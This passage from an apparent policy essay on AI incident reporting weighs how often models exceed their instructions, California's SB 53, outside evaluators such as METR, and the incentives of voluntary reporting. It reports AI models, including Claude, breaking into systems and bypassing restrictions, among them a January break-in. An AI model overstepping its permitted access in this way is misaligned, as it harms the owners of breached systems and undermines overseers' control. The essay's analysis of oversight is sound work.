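The counts also don't show how often models exceed their instructions when they have the chance. Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million, while 9 bad runs out of 43 is 21%. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because most of the transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to break into anything, and the British testers had asked it to hack with its safeguards off. A useful report would give the number of runs in which a model had live internet access and the number in which it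 exceeded its instructions, with separate figures for tests and everyday work.

It should also record which restriction the model bypassed and how the company found out, because people can miss a remedy when details are missing, as happened with the accident forms of the 1920s.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defined these narrowly, mostly as events that cause death or injury or raise the risk of a catastrophe, so a false tip in a spam folder would be unlikely to qualify. A year later Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access, and one of their jobs would be to "report incidents". He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

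Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. The objection about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Still, METR's request for transcripts led to the discovery of the January break-in, so even a weak outside check has been somewhat useful.

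Voluntary reporting also penalises companies that search thoroughly for incidents. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will probably have more incidents to announce than a rival that searches none, and newspapers will report the difference as if the first company's models were more dangerous. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to search in the same way and publish how many transcripts it searched.
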